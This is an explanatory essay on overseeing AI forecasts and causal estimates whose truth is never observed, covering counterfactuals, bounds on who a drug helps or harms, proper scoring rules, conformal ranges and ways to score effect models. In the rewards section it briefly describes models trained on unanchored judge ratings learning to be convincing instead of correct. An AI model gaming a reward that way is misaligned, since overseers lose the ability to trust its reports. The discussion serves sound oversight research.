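# Overseeing AI Predictions Whose Ground Truth Can Never Be Observed

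## Predictions that can never be checked

People usually check a prediction by waiting to see what happens. If a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on a few hundred days, anyone can count how many of those days were rainy and judge how far to trust the forecaster. The same method works for overseeing an AI system if people eventually learn the ground truth, which is the correct answer used to score the prediction. For some questions they never learn it, or they learn it decades after they needed it.

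A doctor might ask an AI system whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it. A health ministry might ask how many people would have died if it had not made vaccination compulsory. A planning office might ask how likely a certain event is in the 2060s. The system will answer each question with a number, but nobody will be able to compare that number with the correct one, or at least not soon enough to matter.

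AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on questions whose answers become known, so people have reason to ask them questions whose answers never will. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that a team of professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus scored 0.26 points per question higher than the ten best bots, a gap well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that anyone can already ask one of these systems how a COVID vaccine mandate would change the number of deaths, compared with leaving vaccination voluntary. It is hard to establish whether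 a good record on elections and prices is a reason to trust the answer about the mandate, because that record consists entirely of questions whose answers could be checked.

### Why the truth is missing

The patient took the drug and got better. Nobody can observe whether he would have recovered without it. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) explains in statistical terms that one can suppose the two outcomes, with and without exposure, have a joint probability distribution, but nobody can ever draw a sample from it. This is impossible in principle, so more data, better sensors or a larger budget would not help. The ministry's question has the same problem, but it concerns a whole country instead of one patient.

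A policy that nobody has enacted is a somewhat different case. Many patients took the drug and many did not, so we can at least observe people in both groups. If parliament voted down a tax and no other parliament ever passed it, there are no cases with the tax to observe. This is mostly a practical problem, because a government could try the tax next year or in two provinces. We can never observe what the tax would have done in the year of the vote, just as we can never observe the patient's other outcome, but an experiment could show what such a tax tends to do.

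Lateness is a practical problem too, and spending more money does little to shorten the wait. Forecasters call the moment when a question receives its official answer its resolution, and for the planning office that is some forty years away. Little feedback arrives in the meantime. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people to forecast risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's follow-up report, covers the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The tournament was mainly about long-term risks, and accuracy on the near-term questions is only indirect evidence about those. An AI developer who wants to correct a model's long-range predictions this year also has only indirect evidence to use.

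The remaining reason is that a prediction can change the outcome, so the outcome we observe may not be the one that would have occurred without the prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that predicts a quiet road, which leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it. In medicine the interference is often deliberate, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors predict a disease partly in order to prevent it. If a model gives a patient an 80 percent risk and the patient stays well after doctors act, the result will count against the model, even though the estimate may have been accurate for the patient without treatment. A forecaster can avoid this problem by keeping the prediction private, so to that extent it is practical. But once people have acted on the prediction, it is impossible in principle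 to observe what would have happened if they had never heard it.

### Two outcomes for every patient

Statisticians write a patient's two potential outcomes as Y(1), the outcome with the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome without it. After the decision, one of them occurs and the other is the counterfactual, the potential outcome under the action not taken. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace this notation to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomized experiments and Donald Rubin's 1974 extension of it.

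The table below is invented and shows the hidden entries as an all-seeing observer would fill them in. A 1 means recovery and a 0 means no recovery.

| Patient | Age | Took the drug | Y(1), with drug | Y(0), without drug | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | under 60 | yes | 1 | hidden (0) | hidden (+1) |
| Ben | under 60 | no | hidden (1) | 1 | hidden (0) |
| Carla | 60 or over | yes | 0 | hidden (1) | hidden (−1) |
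| David | 60 or over | no | hidden (0) | 0 | hidden (0) |

The individual treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0) for one person. The drug cured Ana, made no difference to Ben or David, and kept Carla from recovering. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the mean of these effects among people with the same recorded characteristics. Here it is +0.5 for the two patients under 60 and −0.5 for the two older ones. The average treatment effect is the mean over everybody, which is 0 here even though the drug cured one of the four patients and harmed another.

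In a real study, the entries marked "hidden" would be blank, and so would the entire last column. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, and therefore nobody can observe the effect on that unit. If Ana's hidden 0 were a 1, she would have recovered without the drug and her individual effect would be 0 instead of +1, but the data a researcher could record would be the same. An AI system that predicts the drug cured her and one that predicts it did nothing would therefore fit the data equally well. A bigger study would not fill the column because, as *From controlled to undisciplined data* (2020) observes, each extra person adds one missing outcome along with one observed outcome.

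Holland saw two ways around the problem. One is to assume that things stay the same. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure that the switch caused it, but only because they assume the lamp would otherwise have stayed dark. If the lamp had been flickering all evening, they would no longer feel sure. The assumption is usually safe for a lamp, but not for a fourth grader who has just spent a year on a new arithmetic course, because the child cannot go back and spend the same year on the old one.

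The other way is to give up on the individual and go after the average. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means,

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

and different people can supply the two terms on the right. Those who took the drug give an estimate of the first and those who did not give an estimate of the second. If a coin toss decided who took it, the two groups differ only by luck, and luck shrinks as the groups grow. In the table the method happens to land on the right average, since half of each group recovered. It misses badly on the patients under 60: Ana and Ben both recovered, which suggests an effect of 0 where the truth is +0.5. Two people are far too few. With two thousand the estimate would settle near the truth, and a trial of that size would even put limits on how many people the drug could have helped or harmed. It still would not say whether Ana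 was one of them.

Baishya and Srinivasan (2025), in *An Introduction to Causal Modelling*, describe a patient they call Zeus, who dies on the fifth day after a heart transplant. Any claim about what would have happened to Zeus without the transplant has to rely on data from patients who did not get one and on the assumption that they resemble him in the relevant ways.

The doctor's question is also hard for a reason unrelated to sample size. "Does this drug help people like him?" and "Would he have recovered without it?" can have different answers even when the mechanism is fully understood. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which you are offered $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly. You say heads and lose. Before the toss, heads and tails were equally good calls, so the expected effect of choosing one over the other was zero. But given that you said heads and lost, calling tails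 would have won you $10,000. Answering questions about what would have happened in a particular case whose result is already known generally requires stronger assumptions, which often can't be tested.

A further difficulty for the ministry is that vaccinating one person also affects other people's outcomes, because a person's risk of infection depends on whether their neighbours are vaccinated. Two columns per person, for the outcomes with and without the vaccine, are therefore not enough. The natural unit for the mandate is the whole country, so the table has only one row, and one of its two entries can't be observed.

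An AI system can produce a prediction for any unobserved outcome. Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, proposes doing this systematically by building a simulated copy of each person, possibly with a language model, and running it both with and without the treatment. Researchers can compare the simulated outcomes with real ones wherever real ones exist. This lets them test the system's estimates of average and conditional effects, provided that its accuracy on observed outcomes carries over to unobserved ones. Laudy says the individual effects remain untestable, however well the simulated outcomes match the real ones.

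### Marking a probability

When an outcome does arrive, somebody still has to decide how to mark a forecast of 70 percent, which is neither right nor wrong. The usual tool began in the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about forecasters "playing the system", that is, announcing something other than what they expected because it would earn a better mark. Brier's remedy now goes by the name of the Brier score. In the form that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give for a yes-or-no event, it is

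(p − y)²,

where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better.

Take a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and wonders whether to report that or something bolder. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected scores are:

- reporting 0.7: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21
- reporting 0.9: 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

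The bolder report scores a little better if it rains and much worse if it stays dry. In general, someone who believes q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, gives this term as the lowest possible expected score. The second term, (p − q)², is the penalty for reporting a probability other than q. Here it is 0.2² = 0.04, and it is zero only when p equals q.

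A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. One example is the absolute distance between the forecast p and the outcome y, without the square. Under that score, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, which would train people to exaggerate.

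Brier's own example used ten rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. (His 1950 formula adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so its scores are double the modern ones.) Someone with no skill would have scored 0.42 by saying 30 percent every time, or 0.44 by saying 20 percent. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, and lower is better. Ten forecasts are not many, and on a single one a dishonest report can easily score better by luck. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and it rains, reporting 0.9 scores 0.01 on the modern scale, while reporting 0.7 scores 0.09. Honesty gives a better score in expectation, but it takes many questions for the advantage to show.

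The formula needs a separate y for each of those questions, and there is no y for the patient without the drug, so the score can't be computed. If we instead gave a report of p the score expected if p were correct, that score would be p(1 − p). It is perfect at 0 and at 1, so a model could get a perfect score by being certain of any answer.

### Rewards, and what anchors them

The missing y matters more when scores are used for training as well as grading. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a program assigns the answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with higher rewards more likely. This can be done without showing the model a correct answer. Over many thousands of rounds, the model shifts toward whatever raises the reward, which may not be what the designers intended.

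Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a language model this way to forecast events. The model searches news articles from before a given date and reports probabilities. Its reward is the negative Brier score, so higher is better, with a small penalty for malformed answers. The algorithm runs several attempts at the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose four attempts at a yes-or-no question report 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the event happens. Ignoring the penalty, the rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.25 and −0.49, with an average of −0.21. Training then pushes the model toward the reasoning behind the two higher reports and away from the reasoning behind the two lower ones. If the event had not happened, the same four reports would have pushed the model toward the reasoning behind 0.5 and 0.3 instead, so the direction of training depends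 entirely on the outcome.

A reward is anchored when it depends on the true answer through a channel that the model cannot influence, and unanchored otherwise. The reward that Ye and colleagues used is anchored. Real events determined each outcome, the training program hid it while the model worked, and all the events took place after the release of the model they started from, so it could not have memorized the results. A rating from a judge, meaning a person or another model that grades an answer without knowing the truth, is unanchored because it depends on what the answer says, which the model controls. Training on such a rating can teach a model to be convincing instead of correct. For the traffic service, the outcome is real and anyone can observe it, but the prediction helped cause it, so a reward based on that outcome is also unanchored.

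An anchored reward pushes a model toward the truth, and the model cannot escape that push by being persuasive. The model may still forecast badly, because it can learn slowly or from too few events. For the event in the 2060s, such a reward is possible in principle but would arrive about forty years late. For the patient, a randomized trial could anchor a reward on the drug's average effect, but the drug's effect on him would remain unobservable.

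## What experiments reveal about a single person

Suppose millions of people took part in an ideal trial of the patient's drug. A coin toss decided who got the drug, everyone took what they were assigned, and nobody dropped out. The recovery rate was 60 percent with the drug and 50 percent without it. The average effect is therefore 10 percentage points, and chance could hardly have affected that result in a trial this large.

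The same results could come from a drug that helps one person in ten or from one that helps half of all patients and harms two in five. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) describes it as a common misunderstanding to conclude that the drug helps one in ten. The share of people who benefit is not identified, meaning that unlimited trial data would not determine it without strong, untestable assumptions.

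### Two populations, one trial

Everyone belongs to one of four groups, depending on how they would fare with the drug and without it. Here are two invented populations of 100 people each:

| Group | With the drug | Without the drug | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | recovers | does not recover | 10 | 50 |
| Harmed | does not recover | recovers | 0 | 40 |
| Recovers either way | recovers | recovers | 50 | 10 |
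| Recovers neither way | does not recover | does not recover | 40 | 0 |

If everyone takes the drug, 10 + 50 people recover in Population A and 50 + 10 in Population B. If nobody takes it, 0 + 50 recover in A and 40 + 10 in B. Both populations have a recovery rate of 60 percent with the drug and 50 percent without it, so no trial can distinguish them.

They are also the most extreme populations that fit. The people the drug helps and those who recover either way make up 60 percent, while the people it harms and those who recover either way make up 50 percent. So the share helped must be 10 percentage points larger than the share harmed. The share harmed can't be negative, so at least 10 percent are helped. Everyone the drug helps is among the 50 percent who would not recover without it, so at most 50 percent are helped. The share harmed is therefore between 0 and 40 percent.

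Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. If p₁ is the recovery rate with the drug and p₀ the rate without it, then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share helped ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀),

and trial results alone cannot support a narrower range. They call the share helped the probability of necessity and sufficiency, because for these people the drug is both necessary for recovery and enough to bring it about.

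The doctor is asking about a related quantity, the probability of necessity, which is the probability that a patient who took the drug and recovered would not have recovered without it. In Population A, 60 people recover on the drug and 10 of them needed it to recover, so the probability is 17 percent. In Population B, 50 of the 60 needed it, so the probability is 83 percent.

This gives an overseer a weak test of an AI system. If the system answers the doctor's question for thousands of such patients and its answers average 95 percent, the system is wrong. If they average 20 or 80 percent, the overseer has no basis in the trial for objecting.

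### What narrows the range

The simplest remedy is to assume that the drug harms nobody. That rules out Population B and makes the share helped equal to the average effect, 10 percent. The assumption is hard to check, because a patient harmed by the drug looks just like one who would not have recovered either way.

Data can sometimes refute the assumption, though. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) describes a test that uses the recovery rate among people who choose for themselves whether to take the drug. If the drug harms nobody, no pattern of choices can do better than giving it to everyone or worse than giving it to no one, so this rate must be between 50 and 60 percent. If 65 percent of people recovered when left to choose, the drug must harm at least 5 percent. A rate of 55 percent would be consistent with the assumption but wouldn't prove it.

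Recorded characteristics, such as age, can narrow the range without any such assumption. Suppose half the patients are under 60, and 90 percent of them recover with the drug and 50 percent without it. Among the older half, 30 percent recover with the drug and 50 percent without it. The overall rates are still 60 and 50 percent, but the formula now applies to each half separately. It gives 40 to 50 percent helped among the younger patients and 0 to 30 percent among the older ones. Across all patients, the drug helps 20 to 40 percent and harms 10 to 30 percent. The overall rates alone could not show that it harms anyone.

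Grouping patients by more characteristics may narrow the range further, but each added split leaves fewer patients per group and makes the recovery rates noisier. Researchers can score estimates of each group's average effect on held-out trial data, but even perfect estimates usually leave a range. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) shows that the range shrinks to a single value only if, in every group, at least one of the treatments gives every patient the same outcome. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of which variables affect which to exclude some populations that would otherwise fit the data, which can also narrow the range.

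### Adding what people choose

A survey of people who decided for themselves whether to take a drug is normally a poor guide to its effect, because something such as the severity of the illness affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. Mueller and Pearl make use of this confounding, since people's choices reflect whatever influenced them, including facts about their health that the trial never recorded.

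In their invented example, a trial finds that 49 percent of patients survive with a drug and 21 percent without it, for men and women alike. Then a survey finds that 70 percent of men choose the drug, and that 70 percent survive whether they choose it or not. It is possible to work out from this what the drug does to men:

- The men who choose the drug and survive are 70 percent of 70 percent, or 49 percent of all men. But 49 percent is also the survival rate when every man takes it. So the men who avoid the drug would all have died on it.
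- The men who avoid the drug and survive are 70 percent of 30 percent, or 21 percent of all men. That is also the survival rate when no man takes it. So the men who choose the drug would all have died without it.

The drug therefore saves 49 percent of men and kills 21 percent. Among women, 27 percent of those who choose the drug survive, compared with 70 percent of those who avoid it. By the same arithmetic, the drug saves 28 percent of women and kills none. The trial alone showed no difference between the sexes.

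Mueller and Pearl chose their numbers to give this neat result. Dawid and Senn keep the trial but use a less convenient survey, and get ranges of 28 to 40 percent helped and 0 to 12 percent harmed. These are still narrower than the ranges from the trial alone, which are 28 to 49 percent helped and 0 to 21 percent harmed.

Their more serious objection is that the people in the trial and the people in the survey have to be alike, including in which treatment they would choose for themselves. They doubt this ever holds. The TARGET study of arthritis drugs had two parts with much more in common than a trial and a market survey have. Some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two sets of centres still differed at the start, and so did the results of those who took lumiracoxib.

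Mueller and Pearl concede that taking part in a study can create fears and expectations that change how patients respond, and that trials admit patients by strict health criteria, so combining trial data with observational data takes more elaborate methods than their example uses. In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud add that the pattern linking choices and outcomes must stay the same until the doctor uses it on a new patient.

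The method may be unnecessary even where it works perfectly. In their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud consider what happens if the doctor asks which treatment the patient would have chosen. In a case like the men's, the answer is enough to decide the treatment, because the drug can't harm anyone who would choose it or help anyone who would avoid it. Treating only those who would choose the drug would bring survival to 70 percent, and the doctor could justify the policy from average effects within the two groups.

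### Trying both treatments on one person

With some illnesses, one person can try both treatments at different times. Someone with frequent migraines might take the drug for one attack and a placebo for the next. A single pair of attacks is weak evidence, since one might have been milder anyway. But if the person repeats this over many pairs, taking the drug and placebo in random order, a researcher can see whether the difference recurs, and so distinguish a lasting personal response from chance variation between attacks.

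Such a crossover trial works only if the drug's effect on the person stays the same over time and each dose wears off before the next. Baishya and Srinivasan note that researchers therefore leave a gap between treatments, and that they also allow for changes, such as fatigue, that would occur on any treatment. A crossover trial is impossible with a transplant or when the outcome is death. It is also no use for the doctor's patient, because he has already recovered.

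People may also differ less in their response to a drug than doctors hope. Dawid and Senn describe an experiment in which Shumaker and Metzler gave each volunteer two formulations of a drug, twice each, and compared how much of the drug reached the blood. The researchers found no evidence that the ratio of these amounts varied from person to person. The average over all the volunteers was a better estimate of anyone's ratio than that person's own measurements. This is an extreme case, since the formulations were meant to be equivalent, but it shows the risk of reading a personal response into a few noisy differences.

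A long, careful series of experiments on one migraine sufferer would establish what a drug usually does for that person, but not whether last Tuesday's attack would have passed without it.

### A range for each patient

*Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) shows how to compute a range for each patient's effect, rather than one number for the whole population, and guarantee how often such ranges contain the true effect. It uses conformal inference, which corrects a model's stated uncertainty by checking it against cases the model has not seen. The model can be of any kind, so the method would work with an AI system whose reasoning nobody understands.

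Take a woman whose blood pressure was 130 on a drug. Her pressure without the drug is missing, and a researcher who wants a range that is right 90 percent of the time proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the untreated patients into a training half and a calibration half.
2. Use the training half to fit a model that predicts, from a patient's characteristics, a low and a high value for untreated blood pressure. For this woman it might predict 138 to 152.
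3. For each patient in the calibration half, measure how far the true value fell outside the predicted band, counting it as negative if it fell inside.
4. Find the number that about 90 percent of these misses do not exceed, with a small allowance for the new patient. Say it is 3. Widen every band by 3 at both ends, so that the woman's becomes 135 to 155.
5. Subtract the band from her observed value. The drug changed her blood pressure by somewhere between −25 and −5.

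If treated and untreated patients differ, step 4 gives more weight to the untreated patients who most resemble treated ones. The weights depend on the propensity, the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives the treatment. In a randomized trial, the researcher knows the propensity, and the guarantee holds even in small samples if patients are independent draws from one population, follow their assigned treatment and don't affect one another. Without randomization, the researcher must also assume that the recorded characteristics account for all confounding. The guarantee is then only approximate and requires a good estimate of either the propensity or the spread of outcomes.

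The 90 percent guarantee is an average over patients, so it would hold even if the ranges were right for 95 percent of the younger four-fifths and only 70 percent of the older fifth. Lei and Candès acknowledge this and cite a proof that no method can guarantee useful ranges for every kind of patient without assuming more about the data. The guarantee also averages over treated patients who did well and those who did badly, so the ranges may be right less than 90 percent of the time for those who recovered.

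For patients outside the study, the outcomes with and without treatment are both missing. One solution is to compute a 95 percent range for each outcome and take the smallest and largest possible differences between them. The resulting range contains the true difference at least 90 percent of the time, but it is wide. Lei and Candès also propose training a model on the ranges for people in the study and applying it to patients outside it.

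None of this solves the problem of Populations A and B. When the only outcomes are recovery and no recovery, and half of untreated patients recover, a 90 percent range for the missing outcome has to include both. For a patient who took the drug and recovered, that narrows the effect only to 0 or +1, which the doctor already knew. The method is informative when the missing outcome is fairly predictable. Its coverage is useful in those cases because, in Lei and Candès's simulations, the ranges from other common methods were right much less often than they were supposed to be, even in simple settings.

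### Simulated twins

Laudy proposes five levels of checks for digital twins, the simulated copies of patients that could supply the missing outcomes. The levels from 0 to 3 all compare the simulation with real outcomes:

- Level 0 compares the overall spread of outcomes, separately for treated and untreated people.
- Level 1 does the same within groups of similar people.
- Level 2 compares each person's simulated outcome with the one they actually had.
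- Level 3 compares the simulated average effect with the result of a randomized trial.

A simulator could pass Level 2 and still predict very poorly how people would have fared under the treatment they did not receive, if that treatment works through a mechanism the simulator has learned badly. Level 3 is the best protection against this, because a trial includes real people who took each treatment.

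Level 4 concerns the joint distribution, meaning how each person's outcome with the treatment pairs up with their outcome without it. The researcher varies this pairing to measure how much the share of people helped depends on it. This can't show which pairing is correct, and Laudy proves that no real-world data can.

In Laudy's example, outcomes follow a bell curve with a mean of 6 under treatment and 5 without it, and a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. Two simulators pass Levels 0 to 3 identically but differ in how a person's outcome under treatment correlates with their outcome without it. In one, the correlation is 0.9, so people who do well under treatment also tend to do well without it, and the treatment helps 87 percent of people. In the other, the correlation is −0.5 and the treatment helps 61 percent.

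The true uncertainty is wider than Laudy states, because the share of people helped could be as low as 20 percent, while Laudy puts it at 60 percent or more, whatever the pairing. The two bell curves overlap by about 80 percent, so as many as 80 percent of people could have exactly the same outcome either way.

A language model has to pair the outcomes somehow. Simulating them in separate runs makes them independent given the patient's description. Asking for both in one prompt, or reusing the random seed, pairs them differently. In Laudy's view, all of these methods impose a pairing without providing evidence for it. Crossover trials could provide indirect evidence about the pairing, but only for conditions stable enough to allow such trials.

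Better prediction of observable outcomes helps because conclusions about individuals then depend less on the pairing. Suppose the simulator had enough information about each patient to reduce the standard deviation from 2 to 0.2, with the means still at 6 and 5. The curves would hardly overlap, and the treatment would help at least 98 percent of such patients under any pairing. This claim about individuals would rest on checks anyone can run, as long as the simulator's accuracy carries over to the treatment not received. Current systems are far from achieving this. When Laudy wrote in 2026, no simulator based on a language model had passed the full set of checks for any specific causal question.

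### Whether to ask at all

The statistician Philip Dawid has argued since 2000 that inference should do without unobservable counterfactuals. He and Senn argue that a doctor deciding how to treat the next patient needs only the chances of recovery with and without the drug among similar patients. Choosing the option with the higher chance produces the most recoveries. In the example at the start of this section, the doctor would give everyone the drug, and 60 percent would recover whether they came from Population A or Population B. Learning that they came from B would not change the doctor's decision unless the doctor could also tell how each patient would respond.

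Dawid also doubts that the missing outcome exists. Saying that the patient would definitely have recovered, or definitely not, seems to assume that everything is settled in advance. Even if it were, nobody would have the information needed to work out the answer. *Treatment Effect* (Battey and Edgar, 2026) traces to Dawid and others the related complaint that no observation could prove a claim about such an outcome false.

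Battey and Edgar set that complaint aside and criticize the average effect itself. They imagine that we can see both outcomes for everyone. Suppose a drug triples each person's odds of recovery. Someone with a 50 percent chance goes up to 75 percent, a gain of 25 points, while someone with a 90 percent chance goes up to about 96, a gain of 6. The drug multiplies both people's odds by the same amount, but the average gain depends on how many of each are in the study. Battey and Edgar would instead report the tripling, which carries over to new patients only if the statistical model is right. They accept that this reliance on the model is the most legitimate objection to their approach.

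Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, prove that the ranges for the shares helped and harmed stay the same if outcomes are partly random, so the objection about a deterministic universe matters less than it seems. Randomness does change the meaning of harm, and the share harmed can then be a poor reason to withhold a drug. Under their account, if recovery were pure chance, a useless pill given to people with a 50 percent chance of recovery would "harm" 25 percent of them, the people who fail to recover with the pill but would have recovered by chance without it.

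Still, some people care about the difference between A and B. Mueller and Pearl imagine a painkiller in a trial where 10 percent of patients die with it and 10 percent without it. The drug might have no effect on survival, or it might save 10 percent and kill a different 10 percent. Someone in mild pain might take it in the first case and refuse it in the second. On Dawid and Senn's view this makes no sense, since the patient's risk of death is 10 percent either way. The disagreement is over whether a death the drug causes is worse than a death it fails to prevent, and no trial can settle that. Dawid and Senn stress that the preference can lead to more deaths. A doctor who insists on three people helped for each one harmed would refuse the drug to the men in the earlier example, and 21 percent of them would survive instead of 49 percent.

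Anyone who does give harm extra weight may not need to know exactly how many people the drug harms. Watson and Beckers apply the same three-to-one rule to a trial with survival rates of 49 and 21 percent, where it permits treatment if the drug harms fewer than 14 percent of people. From the trial alone, the share harmed could be as high as 21 percent. Adding an invented survey lowers that upper limit to 16 percent. If we also assume that the drug lowers nobody's chance of recovery, which is weaker than assuming it never harms anyone, the limit falls to 11.5 percent and the rule permits treatment.

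Assigning blame depends more on counterfactuals than choosing treatments does, because the decision is already in the past. To determine whether a chemical caused a worker's cancer, a court needs the probability that the worker would not have developed cancer without the exposure. This is called the probability of necessity, and rules for choosing treatments don't provide it. Tian and Pearl show that, without confounding, this probability is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, the disease rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which guarantees that the exposure was more likely than not the cause. A relative risk of 1.5 guarantees a probability of only one in three, but the true probability could be far higher, so a worker who fails the court's test may still have a good case. Mueller and Pearl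 cite an analysis by Dawid and Musio of whether data on the steps between exposure and disease can narrow the range of possible probabilities.

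## Scoring effect estimates on held-out trial data

A CATE model predicts a treatment's average effect from a patient's recorded characteristics. If age is the only characteristic, an overseer can check each prediction against a trial by comparing treated and untreated patients of that age. With twenty characteristics, a trial may contain only one person with a given combination, so the overseer has nobody to compare that person with.

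Researchers can still rank such models using trial data held out from training. The method works for any model that predicts an effect, from a simple regression to a language model.

### The part of the error that a trial can measure

Write τ for the true average effect among people with a patient's characteristics, and τ̂ for the model's prediction. The natural measure of a model's quality is its mean squared error, E[(τ − τ̂)²], but nobody can compute it without knowing τ. Yu and Sun (2024), in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, get around this by multiplying out the square:

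E[(τ − τ̂)²] = E[τ²] + E[τ̂²] − 2E[ττ̂].

The first term, E[τ²], is unknown, but it is the same for every model, so leaving it out does not change the ranking. The second depends only on the model's predictions. The third involves the true effects, but we can estimate it from trial data.

Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery by 0.2 for patients under 60, who make up half the population, and does nothing for the rest. The constant E[τ²] is then 0.02. Here is how four sets of predictions compare:

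| Prediction, under 60 | Prediction, 60 or over | E[τ̂²] | 2E[ττ̂] | Error minus the constant | Full error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0 |

Lower scores are better, and predicting no effect for anyone always scores exactly 0, so a model with a positive score is worse than no model. The model that predicts 0.4 and 0 identifies exactly the right patients but predicts twice the true effect, so it also scores 0.

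To estimate E[ττ̂], Yu and Sun replace the unknown τ with a number that anyone can calculate from a patient's record. If Y is the outcome and e is the propensity, the number is

η = Y/e for a treated patient, and η = −Y/(1 − e) for an untreated one.

In a trial, the researchers set e, the probability that a patient is treated. If they used a coin toss, a treated patient who recovers counts as +2, an untreated patient who recovers counts as −2, and anyone who does not recover counts as 0. Suppose 70 percent of the younger patients recover with the drug and 50 percent recover without it. Out of 100 younger patients, about 50 take the drug and 35 of those recover, which adds 70. Of the 50 who don't, 25 recover, which subtracts 50. The total is 20, or 0.2 per patient, which equals the true effect (0.7 − 0.5).

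No patient's η is close to 0.2, but the average of η among people with the same characteristics is τ. Averaging τ̂² − 2τ̂η over the whole trial therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the error minus the constant, even if no two people in the trial are alike.

The estimate is noisy. If half of the older patients recover on either treatment, it takes about 3,500 patients to separate "0.1 for everyone" from "0 for everyone" by two standard errors. Subtracting the overall recovery rate of 55 percent from every outcome first leaves the expected score unchanged and reduces the number of patients needed to about 1,600. When researchers compare many models, some will score well by luck. *Reliable Selection of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2025) treats choosing among them as a problem of testing many hypotheses at once, and gives a way to pick the best while controlling the chance of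 error.

A score like this could also serve as an anchored reward, provided the model predicts the outcomes before seeing them. One patient's result would teach the model almost nothing, but training on several thousand would move its estimates toward the true conditional effects.

### Less noise, and a new kind of bias

A more thorough way to reduce the noise is to predict each patient's outcome first and reweight only the surprise. An auxiliary model estimates the patient's chance of recovery with the drug, μ̂₁, and without it, μ̂₀. The doubly robust loss then replaces η with

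μ̂₁ − μ̂₀ + (Y − μ̂₁)/e for a treated patient, and μ̂₁ − μ̂₀ − (Y − μ̂₀)/(1 − e) for an untreated one,

and takes the squared difference between this number and τ̂. For a younger patient with estimated chances of 0.7 and 0.5, who took the drug and recovered, the number is 0.2 + 0.3/0.5 = 0.8. Had he not recovered, it would be 0.2 − 0.7/0.5 = −1.2. Since 70 percent of such patients recover, the average is again 0.2. The name "doubly robust" refers to the fact that the average is right if either the auxiliary model or the propensity is right. In a trial the propensity is known, so a poor auxiliary model adds noise but no bias.

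The R-loss works a little differently. It uses a single estimate m̂ of the patient's chance of recovery, ignoring which treatment he received, and computes

(Y − m̂ − τ̂(T − e))²,

where T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. Among the younger patients m̂ should be 0.6. If the drug's effect is 0.2, treated patients should recover 0.1 more often than that and untreated patients 0.1 less often, and a model loses points to the extent that its predicted effect fails to match this gap.

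Yu and Sun prove that both losses are versions of their own score with a noise-reducing term added, at least in a trial that assigns half the participants to each treatment. In a large enough trial of that kind, all of these scores would rank models the same way. Ge and Díaz (2026), citing earlier work, note in *Orthogonal machine learning for conditional odds and risk ratios* that where propensities vary between patients, the two losses differ only in how much weight they give each patient. The R-loss gives the most weight to patients who could easily have received either treatment.

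Without a trial, researchers must estimate the propensities too, and then which method ranks first can depend on the choice of loss. One popular method, the R-learner, trains a model by minimizing the R-loss. If the R-loss ranks the R-learner first, the R-learner may be the most accurate, or it may just share the loss's assumptions, a problem Yu and Sun compare to a player also acting as referee.

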